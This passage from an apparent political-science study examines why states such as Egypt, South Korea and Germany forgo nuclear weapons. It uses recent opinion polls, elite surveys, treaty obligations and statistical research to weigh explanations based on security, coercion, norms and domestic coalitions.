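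Egypt relaunched its nuclear power programme in 2006, after what Agence France-Presse's *Egypt's nuclear bombshell, new era or marketing ploy?* (2006) described as a twenty-year freeze. In 2009 it invited Russia to compete for the first plant, according to a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In 2015 the two governments agreed that Russia, which had built Egypt's first reactor, would build four more at El Dabaa and lend most of the money. Construction began in 2022, more than forty years after Egypt ratified the treaty to get plants of this kind, and engineers installed the first reactor's pressure vessel in November 2025. These are light-water reactors under IAEA safeguards, so they are a poor route to a bomb.

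Egypt has made a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a central aim of its foreign policy. In 1990 Mubarak widened the older proposal for a nuclear-free zone to cover all three. When NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, Arab governments secured a resolution calling for such a zone. At the 2010 review conference Egypt won agreement to hold a regional meeting in 2012, but the meeting did not take place. Israel remains outside the treaty, so the campaign has not achieved what Egypt wanted when it withheld ratification. The campaign does give the government an answer to domestic critics who ask why Egypt has accepted limits that Israel has not.

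Egyptian leaders have also been somewhat ambiguous when speaking about Israel's weapons. In a 1998 interview, Mubarak said that a "balance of power is a must" and that he was worried about having no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons while Israel did as it liked. He made no known move towards a bomb afterwards. NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Overview* reports concern among scholars that Iran's nuclear activities could lead Egypt to change its policy, but judges that Egypt now seems to regard developing nuclear weapons as against its national interests.

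After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, helped organize a joint statement by Arab and Muslim governments that condemned the attack, renewed the call for a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and urged every state in the region to join the NPT. Egypt won no new commitment to the zone at the failed 2026 NPT review conference.

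## South Korea and Germany since 2022

Unlike Egypt, South Korea and Germany have an American security guarantee. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, Germany faces a nuclear-armed Russia, and both depend heavily on exports. Doubts about the guarantee have grown in both countries since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Donald Trump's return to the presidency in 2025, yet neither has built a bomb. Most South Koreans say in polls that they want a national bomb, while most Germans say they do not.

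Both countries have had to decide before whether to forgo nuclear weapons. South Korea's military government ran a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up under American pressure. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 but ratified it only in 1975, after a long dispute in parliament.

### How many South Koreans want a bomb

The Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul, has polled South Koreans about a national bomb since 2010 and has always found a majority in favour. Support was lowest in 2018, at 54.8 percent. It reached 80 percent in February 2026, according to the institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026). Gallup Korea and the East Asia Institute (EAI), a research institute in Seoul, found smaller majorities that summer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026) reports the EAI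 poll.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Sample | What people were asked to support | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asan Institute | 7–11 February | 1,000 | South Korea should develop nuclear weapons | 80% | 14.3% |
| EAI | 20–21 July | 1,547 | Possessing nuclear weapons if the North Korean nuclear threat persists | 69.1% | 19.6% |
| Gallup Korea | 25–27 August | 1,001 | South Korea should possess nuclear weapons | 65% | 30% |

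The wording does not explain the differences between the polls, since the EAI question mentions the North Korean threat but did not produce the highest figure. Gallup interviewed people by telephone, and only 9.5 percent of those it reached took part, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Poll finds 65 percent of South Koreans support nuclear armament*. The method may therefore matter as much as the question. But no pollster finds a majority against the bomb, and support crosses party lines. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) puts support at 78 percent among supporters of the conservative People Power Party and 60 percent among those of the governing Democratic Party.

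South Koreans would also rather have their own nuclear weapons than host American ones. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research institute, 71 percent favoured a national arsenal and 56 percent favoured the deployment of American weapons in the country (The Japan Times, 2022). When asked to choose, 67 percent picked the national arsenal and 9 percent the American deployment.

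The obvious explanation is declining trust in the United States. Pew Research Center's *How South Koreans view their relationship with the US* (2026) found that 57 percent of South Koreans called it a reliable partner in spring 2026, down from 83 percent in 2022. According to Goddard's *Majority of South Koreans Want Nuclear Arms* (2026), Bloomberg connected the August poll with Trump's unilateral decision to curtail joint military exercises. But the EAI had found slightly higher support for nuclear arms a month earlier, so the August figure is not evidence of a jump.

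The data on trust do not fit that explanation well. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the share of South Koreans who thought the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them rose from 48.9 to 59.1 percent in the Asan polls, and support for a national bomb rose too. Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, found in the EAI's 2023 poll that support for the bomb remained high among people who trusted the guarantee. About 90 percent of respondents expected the United States to respond militarily to a North Korean nuclear attack, although only 34.4 percent expected it to use nuclear weapons.

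Kim and Jeong think South Koreans who want a bomb are worried about the future. They compare the attitude to preventive war, in which a state that expects to grow weaker fights before that happens. In the 2023 data, people who expected American power to decline relative to China's, or relations with the North to get worse, were more likely to want a bomb. This association from a single year does not show whether the pessimism came before the wish for a bomb. Someone who already wants a bomb may look for reasons to expect American decline.

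The American guarantee still seems to matter. In April 2023 Washington and Seoul issued the Washington Declaration, which promised closer consultation on American nuclear planning. EAI polls put support for a national bomb at 69.6 percent in 2022, 58.5 percent in 2023 and 71.4 percent in 2024, so the declaration may have lowered support for about a year. The Korea Institute for National Unification, a state research institute, also recorded a fall, from 71.3 percent in 2021 to 60.2 percent in 2023. According to NK News, its researchers attributed the fall more to domestic quarrels over the issue than to the North Korean threat.

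### What happens when pollsters name the price

Saying yes to a bomb in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. Since 2022 the Asan Institute has therefore also asked whether people would still want one if it could bring international sanctions, and it has since added other possible consequences. *Worth the Squeeze* (Lee and Kang 2025) compares asking about a bomb without mentioning consequences to asking people whether they would like a luxury sports car. Lee and Kang told respondents in one question that a bomb could weaken trust between South Korea and the United States "and potentially lead to the withdrawal of U.S. forces", and in another that it could require weapons plants, waste facilities and nuclear tests in South Korea.

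| Cost named in the question | For / against, March 2025 | For / against, February 2026 | For in 2026, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% / 23.8% | 80.0% / 14.3% | 84.8% |
| International sanctions | 68.1% / 31.9% | 63.0% / 27.4% | 69.7% |
| Withdrawal of American forces | 59.2% / 40.8% | 52.2% / 34.9% | 59.9% |
| Weapons plants and tests in South Korea | 57.2% / 42.8% | 54.1% / 34.9% | 60.8% |

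In both 2025 and 2026, a majority of South Koreans still wanted the bomb when asked to consider either sanctions or an American withdrawal, but mentioning these consequences reduced support by more in 2026. The published figures for 2025 add up to 100 percent, while those for 2026 leave some people undecided, so the fairest comparison excludes the undecided. On that basis, support rose by more than eight points when the question mentioned no consequences and hardly changed when it mentioned either one. Most of the record increase came from people who change their minds when told of the consequences.

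A KINU survey found a much larger drop. In April and May 2023, KINU interviewed about 1,000 people face to face. It asked how likely they thought each of six harmful consequences of building a bomb was, and then whether nuclear weapons would still be necessary in spite of them. Support fell from 60.2 percent to about 36 or 37 percent, as The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament* reports. In the Asan survey that year, support fell only from 66.7 to 61.1 percent when the question mentioned sanctions. Asan told people only that sanctions "could" follow, while KINU had them consider each consequence before answering.

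Neither survey is strictly an experiment, because the pollsters did not randomly assign people to hear about different costs. People who have just said they want a bomb may also repeat the answer to be consistent. Lee and Kang describe one study that did vary the information, telling people that sanctions would reduce their income for six months to six years, or permanently. Hearing about these specific losses lowered support for the bomb.

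Judging by the KINU figures, somewhat more than a third of South Koreans would want the bomb even with several serious consequences in mind. Perhaps another quarter want it only if the consequences are left vague. The Asan questions name the consequences one at a time, but Lee and Kang think that in reality all of them could come at once. They interpret the headline figures more as dissatisfaction with the current means of deterrence than as a settled wish to build a weapon.

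### Officials and experts in Seoul

People close to power in South Korea are much less enthusiastic. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed people he calls strategic elites, including current and former officials, legislators, scholars, think tank experts and company executives. His 2024 survey covered 175 people, according to NK News. *Breaking Bad*, the study based on it, reports that 34 percent wanted a national bomb, 53 percent opposed one and 13 percent were unsure. Opponents mainly cited international condemnation, damage to the country's reputation and sanctions.

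In *Breaking Bad*, 51 percent of the opponents said they would support a bomb if the American commitment failed, for example through a withdrawal of ground troops. These respondents are about 27 percent of the whole sample, and if they all switched, supporters would make up roughly 61 percent, close to the proportion among the general public. Opponents who had to pick a nuclear option differed from the public in preferring a share in an ally's weapons to a national arsenal by almost five to one.

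CSIS repeated the survey in South Korea and Japan and finished collecting responses in late October 2025. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports that 75 percent of the South Koreans and nearly 80 percent of the Japanese opposed nuclear weapons for their country or were unsure. The South Korean figure was 66 percent in the 2024 survey. Scepticism therefore did not weaken after Trump's return to office, contrary to the guarantee explanation, although the two surveys may have reached different people. The experts at CSIS thought that a Japanese bomb could raise South Korean support more than a reduction in American troops would. A summary by the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies, *Professor Kristi Govella publishes new article*, also stresses that each country's choice depends on the other's.

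Government policy has followed elite opinion. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, said that South Korea might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew worse. Three months later, in the Washington Declaration, he reaffirmed the country's commitment to the NPT. Lee Jae Myung, a progressive who became president in June 2025, promised in Washington two months later that South Korea would comply with the treaty. *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026), an August article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that officials in Seoul had repeatedly ruled out a bomb because of the threat of sanctions, and that Lee still sought a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons.

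Lee's government has also moved closer to acquiring enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under an agreement with the United States, South Korea needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. In November 2025 Washington said it would support a process leading to both for civil purposes, and approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. According to Sputnik, Seoul published a plan in May 2026 for at least three submarines of about 8,000 tonnes, fuelled by low-enriched uranium, with the first in service in the late 2030s. Low-enriched fuel is unsuitable for a bomb, but enrichment plants would give South Korea much more latent capability to build one.

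Stopping short of a weapon has looked less advantageous since the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Sneider argues in *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* that South Korea and Japan may have enough capability to alarm their adversaries but too little to deter them. That could be a reason to go further or to give up the approach. The war also showed the danger of being known to be close to a bomb without yet having one.

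### Germany's legal bars and its search for another umbrella

Germany is under a stricter legal obligation than South Korea. Both are non-nuclear members of the NPT, which allows withdrawal. Germany is also bound by the Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany, which the two German states signed with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France in September 1990, before unification. In Article 3, both German governments reaffirmed that they renounced the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and declared that a united Germany would abide by this. Unlike the NPT, this treaty has no withdrawal clause. If Germany built a bomb, it would therefore break a promise to Russia and to its three main allies, including Britain and France, which it is now asking for more protection.

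The 1990 treaty on German reunification allows Germany to rely on other countries' nuclear weapons for protection, and it bars foreign nuclear weapons only from the former East Germany. Under NATO's nuclear sharing, the United States keeps bombs at Büchel, in western Germany, which it controls in peacetime and German aircraft would carry in a war.

Friedrich Merz began looking for a supplement to the American guarantee before he became chancellor, saying days before the February 2025 election that Germany should discuss nuclear protection with France and Britain. President Emmanuel Macron offered to open a debate on the subject that March. In July, France and Britain declared that they could coordinate their independent nuclear forces and that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. Merz told the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 that he was holding confidential talks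 with Macron, and that Germany would keep its legal obligations and its place in NATO's nuclear sharing. In March 2026, Macron invited allies, including Germany, to take part in French nuclear exercises, but kept the decision to use the weapons for the French president alone.

These talks are about protection by other countries, and neither governing party has proposed a German arsenal. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who have governed together since May 2025, both support nuclear sharing but disagree about going further. In mid-2025 Jens Spahn, who leads the Christian Democrats in parliament, called for a European deterrent in which Germany would play a leading part, and several Social Democrats objected. Some politicians in the far-right Alternative for Germany want a national bomb, while the Left wants the American bombs removed. *Die Bombe für Deutschland?*, a study by Greenpeace,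 which campaigns against nuclear weapons, weighs a French and British umbrella, a joint European deterrent and a German force as separate options. The German debate has mostly been about the first two.

German voters are more cautious about nuclear weapons than South Korean voters. In a Forsa poll for the magazine Stern in March 2025, about three in ten Germans wanted their country to have its own, and almost two-thirds opposed it. Some German polls have also found majorities for removing the American bombs, as Lee and Kang point out. Germans still regard Russia as a serious threat, and they support more troops, civic service and closer European defence cooperation, according to a study published by the TUM School of Management in February 2026. Many South Koreans who fear North Korea want a bomb, but Germans who fear Russia apparently want a stronger army and stronger allies instead.

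Trust in the United States does not explain why South Koreans want a bomb more than Germans do. In a global survey by KINU (2025) that included Germany, 71 percent of South Koreans said they trusted the American nuclear umbrella. KINU's lead researcher said this was more than twice the level in other countries, according to a press report that a blog reposted (weirdquery, *3 in 4 Americans back maintaining, increasing U.S. troop presence in Korea*, 2025). If that comparison covers Germany, fewer than about 36 percent of Germans trust the umbrella, so the public that trusts American protection less also wants a bomb less.

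### Which cause holds both countries back

A public belief that the bomb is illegitimate cannot explain why both countries abstain, because South Korea abstains without one. Such a belief may still be sufficient in Germany, where a government that wanted a bomb would have to overcome both the voters and the 1990 treaty. The South Korean case also does not rule out norms among the people who make the decision. The experts in Cha's survey worried about condemnation and reputation, which Rublee would call social conformity. But they also worried about sanctions, and people who fear losing exports often describe that fear as concern for their country's reputation.

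The South Korean evidence gives some support to Solingen's view that governments whose supporters live by trade avoid the bomb. Officials cite sanctions, and Cha's sample included company executives. China, South Korea's largest trading partner, could also impose sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy* lists intense economic coercion among China's possible responses to a South Korean bomb. But ordinary South Koreans favour both trade and the bomb. In a survey by the Korea Economic Institute (2026), a Washington organisation that promotes dialogue between the United States and South Korea, majorities in South Korea, Japan and the United States endorsed free trade, and 68 percent of South Koreans wanted a bomb if the North's programme continued. The People Power Party has close ties to business, yet its voters are the keenest on nuclear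 arms. If a trading coalition is holding South Korea back, it is acting through executives and ministries, against the wishes of many of its own voters.

The remaining guarantee and fear of American punishment are harder to separate, since the United States both protects the ally and would punish it. American withdrawal has opposite effects in two surveys. In the Asan question, withdrawal results from building the bomb, and public support for the bomb falls by 28 points. In Cha's question, withdrawal comes first, and half of the elite opponents switch to supporting the bomb. Troops that have already left can no longer be withdrawn as a penalty. A South Korean government might therefore hold back because it values the troops or because it fears Washington's anger, and it would act the same way in either case until the troops left.

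Washington would probably be hostile to a South Korean bomb. In a Korea Economic Institute poll of autumn 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed one, although 58 percent backed South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, according to The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026). The Korea Economic Institute's *America's Nuclear Red Line* reports that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats were also opposed in 2025. But voters do not decide on sanctions, and a president can ignore them. South Korea also has more to lose than Germany from a dispute with the United States over nuclear trade, because its nuclear power stations run on imported enriched uranium, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. If the threat of losing that trade were the main restraint, Germany's interest in a bomb should have grown once it no longer needed the fuel, but there is little sign that it did.

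Because both countries depend on trade and on the United States, comparing them cannot show which dependence matters more. A survey could help separate the two by randomly assigning South Korean officials and executives to different scenarios. In one, American troops would leave but nobody would impose sanctions. In another, the United States would accept a South Korean bomb and keep its troops there, but China would cut off trade. If support for a bomb rose sharply in the first, the American security guarantee would be the stronger restraint. If support stayed low in the second, the stronger restraint would be the threat of losing trade with China. Cha's results by occupation would also help, since Solingen's theory predicts that executives in exporting firms oppose a bomb more firmly than retired officers do.

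The next CSIS survey may provide a rougher test, since the last one ended ten months before Trump curtailed the joint exercises in August 2026. If the guarantee is what restrains South Korea's elites, more of them should favour a bomb in the next survey. If they remain opposed while American protection visibly weakens, trade or reputation becomes the better explanation. Records of what American officials told Seoul in private would show whether threats played a part. Gerzhoy found evidence of such threats against West Germany only after the archives opened.

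Pollsters have mostly asked Germans whether their country should have its own nuclear weapons at a time when American bombs are still at Büchel, so opinion after an American departure is untested. A survey could ask the same question on the assumption that those bombs had gone and France had declined to replace them. The answers would show how much of the German majority against a national bomb opposes it out of conviction, and how much because Germans still have protection.

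## How to tell norms and domestic politics from security and coercion

Researchers could survey South Korean officials and ask them to imagine that American troops had left and nobody would impose sanctions, but they can't put such a question to the Swedish cabinet of 1966 or to Sadat. To explain past decisions, they depend on dates, documents and comparisons between countries, each of which has its own weaknesses.

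### Why the causes are hard to separate

The possible causes of restraint often occur within a few years of one another. South Africa dismantled its weapons while the Cold War was ending, apartheid was collapsing and the NPT was gaining members. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* (2021) reports that scholars still disagree about whether the fading Soviet threat influenced the decision. It adds that opposition to the bomb was central to the movement that brought political change, so the norm and the change of government are hard to treat as separate causes. Menem and Collor also took office as the Cold War was ending, and both opened their economies under more foreign pressure than the generals had faced.

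Leaders also tend to give reasons that suit them. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) begins with two examples. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." This supports the security model, but it also suited his service, which wanted the nuclear money for submarine reactors. Bhutto, as Pakistan's prime minister, said that if his country had enough conventional arms, it would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme. He may have meant it, or he may have been trying to get tanks and aircraft.

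Restraint also leaves fewer records than a weapons programme, which produces budgets, plants and scientists' memoirs. A decision to do nothing may produce no document at all. In 1961 Egypt left a West German reactor offer unanswered for months, and historians can only guess why because so few Egyptian papers are available. Successful threats are even harder to trace, because neither government has much reason to publicize them.

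Sagan noticed that the governments that promoted the nonproliferation norm also put pressure on states that defied it. A government that says it is honouring the NPT would therefore use the same words whether it believed in the norm or feared Washington.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations mostly predict that the states in this history would hold back, but they differ on when, and on what would happen afterwards. Hymans and Solingen state some of the predictions below, and the rest follow from the arguments.

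| Explanation | When the state stops | What private papers say | What a change of leader does | What follows when a guarantee weakens | What happens to latent capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | After a threat fades or protection improves | Estimates of threats and of the bomb's military use | Little, if the threat stays the same | Interest in the bomb revives | The state keeps it as insurance |
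| Inducement | When the benefit is on offer | Talk of prices and terms | Little, while the benefit lasts | Little, unless protection was the benefit | The state gives up only what the bargain requires |
| Coercion | After a believable threat | Fear of punishment, often with resentment | Little, while the threat stands | Restraint loosens, because the protector has less to take away | The state keeps what outsiders cannot see |
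| Norms | After the norm spreads, whatever happens to the threat | Talk of what a respectable state does, even in private | Little, if many people share the belief | Restraint continues | The state opens it to inspection and has no plan to use it |
| Identity | When a leader with a different idea of the nation takes office | Pride, fear and comparisons with rivals | A great deal | A fearful leader seeks another protector, while one who is also proud turns to the bomb | Proud leaders without an enemy develop it further |
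| Coalitions | When supporters of open trade gain power | Worry about lenders, exports, costs and rivals at home | Little, unless the new leader has different supporters | Little, while trade and credit continue | The government cuts it or opens it to inspection |

Dates are most useful for ruling out causes. The Lucens accident came too late to explain the Swiss decision, and the NPT came too late to explain why Sweden ended its preparations in 1966. The security prediction fails for Egypt between 1967 and 1973 and for Switzerland, where ministers refused to fund centrifuges within about a year of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. It does better for Sweden, if the officers' belief in American protection counts as protection. The coalition prediction fits the binding commitments that Argentina and Brazil made in 1990 and 1991. The inducement prediction fits Egypt's ratification of the NPT in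 1981, when suppliers would not otherwise sell it reactors.

The private papers contain more military argument than the norms explanation would suggest. Erlander told Undén that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable, Spühler told the Swiss cabinet that nuclear weapons would hardly improve the country's defence, and Australia's diplomats doubted that it could build a credible deterrent. The papers also show fear for the country's reputation, especially in Switzerland. But ministers and officials write for an audience, and an official who thinks the bomb is wrong may still give military reasons because those are the ones his colleagues will accept. Erlander's private conversation is therefore better evidence of motive than a cabinet paper.

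An election usually replaces the leader and his supporters together, so the most useful cases are those in which only one changed. Gorton took over from Holt in 1968 with the same governing parties behind him, and policy on the NPT soon shifted, as Hymans's theory predicts and Solingen's does not. In Brazil, Itamar Franco courted nationalists after Collor resigned in 1992, yet the lower house approved the inspection agreements. Pressure from the economic ministry fits Solingen's theory, but the agreements had also become harder to abandon. After 1975 Malcolm Fraser kept Whitlam's nuclear policy, so by then Australian restraint did not depend on one leader's idea of the nation.

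Evidence about weakening guarantees is scarce because most of these states never had one. Australia did, and it ratified the NPT less than four years after Nixon told allies to carry more of their own defence, contrary to what the security explanation predicts. South Korea's earlier behaviour fits that explanation. President Park Chung-hee began his secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew an army division and improved its relations with China, according to Farago's *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025). But in the CSIS surveys, the share of South Korean elites who opposed a bomb or were unsure rose after Trump returned to office.

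A guarantee affects policy only as far as leaders believe in it. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) describes a 1977 meeting in Seoul at which a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States extend to his country the "nuclear umbrella policy" it gave Japan. South Korea already had an alliance treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil, and the astonished ambassador complained to Washington about ignorance at senior levels of the government. Swedish officers had made the opposite mistake in the 1960s and relied on a nuclear umbrella that nobody had promised them. Scholars therefore need to establish when leaders believed they were protected, as well as when a treaty was signed.

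Latent capability does little to distinguish the explanations, because most of these states kept some. Switzerland kept a committee and a few tonnes of uranium, Whitlam supported enrichment research, and Argentina and Brazil let inspectors into plants they had built in secret. Whether a state hides its plants is more revealing than whether it has them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, argues that civil nuclear programmes also restrain the states that run them, although officials have feared since the 1940s that they would lead to bombs. The programmes attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and they give the state more to lose if suppliers cut it off.

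### Statistical studies

A study of one country cannot show how often a cause operates, so some scholars compare many states over many years. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to the bomb into exploring the idea, pursuing weapons and acquiring them. They used hazard models, which estimate how a condition such as an alliance changes a state's chance of entering a stage in a given year, if it has not already done so. Moves towards the bomb were strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's security guarantee and weak integration into the world economy.

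The finding about trade seems to support Solingen's argument, but it also fits a coercion argument. A state that trades heavily has more to lose from sanctions, so it may hold back out of fear even if its leaders' supporters want a bomb. How much a state trades is also weak evidence of who governs it.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), studied separately why states start nuclear weapons programmes and why they come to possess the weapons. Security concerns and technical capability helped explain which states started programmes. NPT members were less likely to start one, although the treaty had not deterred proliferation worldwide.

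The result for members is hard to interpret because states choose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that the ideal test would assign membership at random, which is impossible, and that countries with no interest in the bomb join gladly. Suppose that 80 of 100 states never want a bomb and all of them join, while the other 20 are tempted and half of them join. If the treaty has no effect, and two of the ten tempted members and two of the ten outsiders start programmes, then about 2 percent of the 90 members start one, compared with 20 percent of the outsiders, and membership wrongly looks like a strong restraint.

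Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt avoided part of this problem by studying only states that had begun nuclear weapons activities and given them up. This excludes states that never wanted the bomb, which could make the NPT look more effective than it was. Müller and Schmidt credit the norm that the treaty expresses with much of the change. However, their approach depends heavily on when each programme ended. Sweden counts as a success for the treaty if its programme ended with ratification in 1970, but much less clearly if it ended with the 1966 budget.

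Alexander Montgomery and Sagan criticized the whole literature in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) for its uncertain dates, missing data and crude measures of domestic politics and norms. A single judgement can matter a lot, such as whether to code Argentina as having had a weapons programme, which Hymans denies.

Many of the later studies also share their data. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of articles in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, write that most of the articles measure proliferation with the standard codings of Singh and Way and of Jo and Gartzke, or with improved versions of them. When several such studies agree, an error in the shared data may have affected them all. Gartzke and Kroenig report a finding that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build a bomb, which fits Singh and Way. They also cite Brown and Kaplow, who found that the IAEA's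 technical cooperation raises the probability of proliferation. This seems to count against inducement as an explanation, because the agency's help is one of the benefits that members receive for restraint. But states that hope to build a bomb may be especially likely to seek help, so the aid need not have caused the programmes.

Simple counts can mislead about alliances too. According to Lanoszka, about thirty states have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, and over half of them were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s five of fourteen NATO allies had done so (36 percent), compared with one of seven Warsaw Pact members (14 percent). These counts don't show that American guarantees encourage proliferation. Many American allies were rich and could build reactors, and the numbers are so small that one more Warsaw Pact state would have raised that alliance's share to 29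 percent. Hazard models are designed partly to compare states with similar wealth and danger, so they can find that guarantees reduce interest in the bomb even though many protected states considered one.

The political scientist Mark Bell made the most thorough check on this research in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016). He used three methods to test 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as significant. Extreme bounds analysis repeats a calculation with many combinations of other variables to see whether a result holds. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and checks how well it predicts the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees, each of which sorts the cases by whichever variables separate them best, and can find patterns that a simple formula would miss.

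Most of the variables Bell tested did not strongly explain which states had sought weapons, and even fewer improved predictions. He concludes that the quantitative findings are more tentative than scholars usually think. This is unsurprising, because he tested about as many variables as there are states that ever considered the bomb. Threats, trade or norms may still have an effect, since a real cause can be hard to detect in so few cases, especially if it works only in combination with another. Historians also have few cases to work with, so a scholar with six explanations and eight countries can usually find an explanation that fits each country.

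PNNL, a US government research laboratory, built models to reproduce the categories that Singh and Way had assigned to states. A model with social factors predicted the categories better than one with technical factors alone. The developers admitted that the models were imperfectly calibrated, and any mistakes in Singh and Way's categories would carry over into them. The finding still supports the view that technical ability is only part of what leads a state to the bomb.

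Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) argue in *When Leaders Matter* that leaders who were once rebels are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Their measure has an advantage over Hymans's scores because a leader's past as a rebel cannot be a by-product of his nuclear policy. But the measure is much narrower than a leader's conception of the nation, and it would not have distinguished Gorton from Menzies.

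### The case for coercion

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring states that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. American law made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. Since then, the governments that went ahead anyway have been isolated ones with little to lose, and imposing sanctions on them has usually failed. If Miller is right, the record of sanctions actually imposed understates their effect.

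The same kind of selection affects the NPT figures, but in the opposite direction. States without interest in the bomb make the treaty look more effective than it is, while states that give in before anyone punishes them make sanctions look less effective than they are. Miller's argument also weakens Solingen's claim that the regimes that sought weapons were inward-looking because of what their supporters wanted, since inward-looking regimes may have been the only ones that the threat of sanctions could not deter.

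The cases support Miller unevenly. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia made their main decisions before the late 1970s, so they cannot be examples of the effect he describes, though Washington could already pressure them. Argentina and Brazil at first responded to the 1978 American law by secretly speeding up their enrichment work. South Korea today fits his argument best, since its officials cite sanctions as a reason not to build a bomb and it depends on American trade, troops and fuel.

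Lanoszka doubts that Washington's power was as great as Miller and Gerzhoy suggest. Miller holds that other governments learned from how the United States suppressed nuclear work in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Lanoszka replies that American officials acted quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, so it is unclear how widely other governments noticed. Both countries also resumed suspicious nuclear activities after the pressure. The American campaign against the South Korean programme ran from 1974 to 1976, but a new scare followed when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw American ground forces. Breaches of safeguards continued into the early 1980s.

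His objection to Gerzhoy is that if an ally seeks a bomb because it fears abandonment, a threat to abandon it should make the fear worse. A possible answer is that the threat is conditional, so a government that believes it will keep its protector if it gives up the programme has a reason to stop. This works only if the ally trusts the promise that comes with the threat, and an ally that has just watched troops leave has less reason to trust it.

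Lanoszka's main conclusion is that preventing an ally's interest in the bomb is easier than ending it. He argues that American troops stationed in a country reassure it more than words or even tactical nuclear weapons do, because the troops could take part in fighting and they make the guarantee visible. An ally that expects a large withdrawal it did not agree to may start hedging or begin a weapons programme. The protector then has difficulty stopping the programme, and its best lever is the ally's dependence on the protector's trade and technology. Lanoszka also warns that an ally may give up its programme for reasons that have little to do with American pressure.

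The Swedish and Swiss records also support that conclusion, though Lanoszka's book does not depend on them. Neither country was a US ally, and officers and scientists in both kept working on the nuclear option for years after ministers had lost interest. A programme creates its own supporters, and any government that wants to stop it, whether foreign or domestic, has to overcome their opposition.

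### Security beneath the other causes

Farago accepts that norms and domestic politics affect nuclear decisions but argues that security influences both, so neither can replace the security model. He reexamines several of Sagan's cases and adds Iran and North Korea.

Sagan argues that quarrels among Indian officials and politicians explain why India took ten years to answer China's nuclear test with its own. Farago, drawing on Šumit Ganguly, replies that threats decided who won those quarrels. In the late 1950s Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, who opposed nuclear weapons in public, let his chief nuclear scientist, Homi Bhabha, study all aspects of nuclear power in case India later needed a deterrent. After the Chinese test, Nehru's successor asked the superpowers for security guarantees and told Bhabha to shorten the time needed to make a nuclear explosive. Indira Gandhi also failed to get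 satisfactory guarantees, and American pressure during the 1971 war with Pakistan helped convince her that India should go further.

Iran is his clearest example of a norm giving way. Ayatollah Khomeini, who came to power in 1979, believed nuclear weapons violated the Islamic idea of a just war. He froze contracts for foreign reactors and cut the atomic agency's staff and research. Iraq invaded in 1980 and later used chemical weapons, while the Soviet Union, France and other states armed it. Iran resumed its nuclear work in 1984 and later obtained centrifuge designs from Pakistan's A. Q. Khan. Ali Akbar Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, told the Revolutionary Guard in 1988 that moral teachings were "not very effective when war reaches a serious position".

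North Korea made the opposite decision in 1994. Kim Jong-il agreed to freeze and gradually dismantle the nuclear programme, although the army objected and the official ideology demanded self-reliance. The country was close to economic collapse, and the agreement offered guarantees, two reactors and better relations with the United States. It broke down in 2002.

These histories show that danger can overcome a norm or a powerful ministry. They can't show how often it does, because Farago chose Iran and North Korea as countries where security had strongly influenced the outcome. The Iranian case also suggests that the norm delayed the programme. Some of Khomeini's colleagues had wanted a bomb since 1979, but he held out for about five years, most of them at war. If the programme resumed in 1984 mainly because of the war, the norm may have kept it closed until then.

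Farago also uses the word "security" broadly. For North Korea it includes saving the economy and the ruling family, so aid that most scholars would call an inducement becomes part of the security model. For South Africa it includes keeping weapons away from whoever took over after apartheid, which Sagan had classed as domestic politics. By this definition, a president who opens the economy to stay in power is also pursuing security, so Solingen's theory becomes part of the security model it was meant to challenge.

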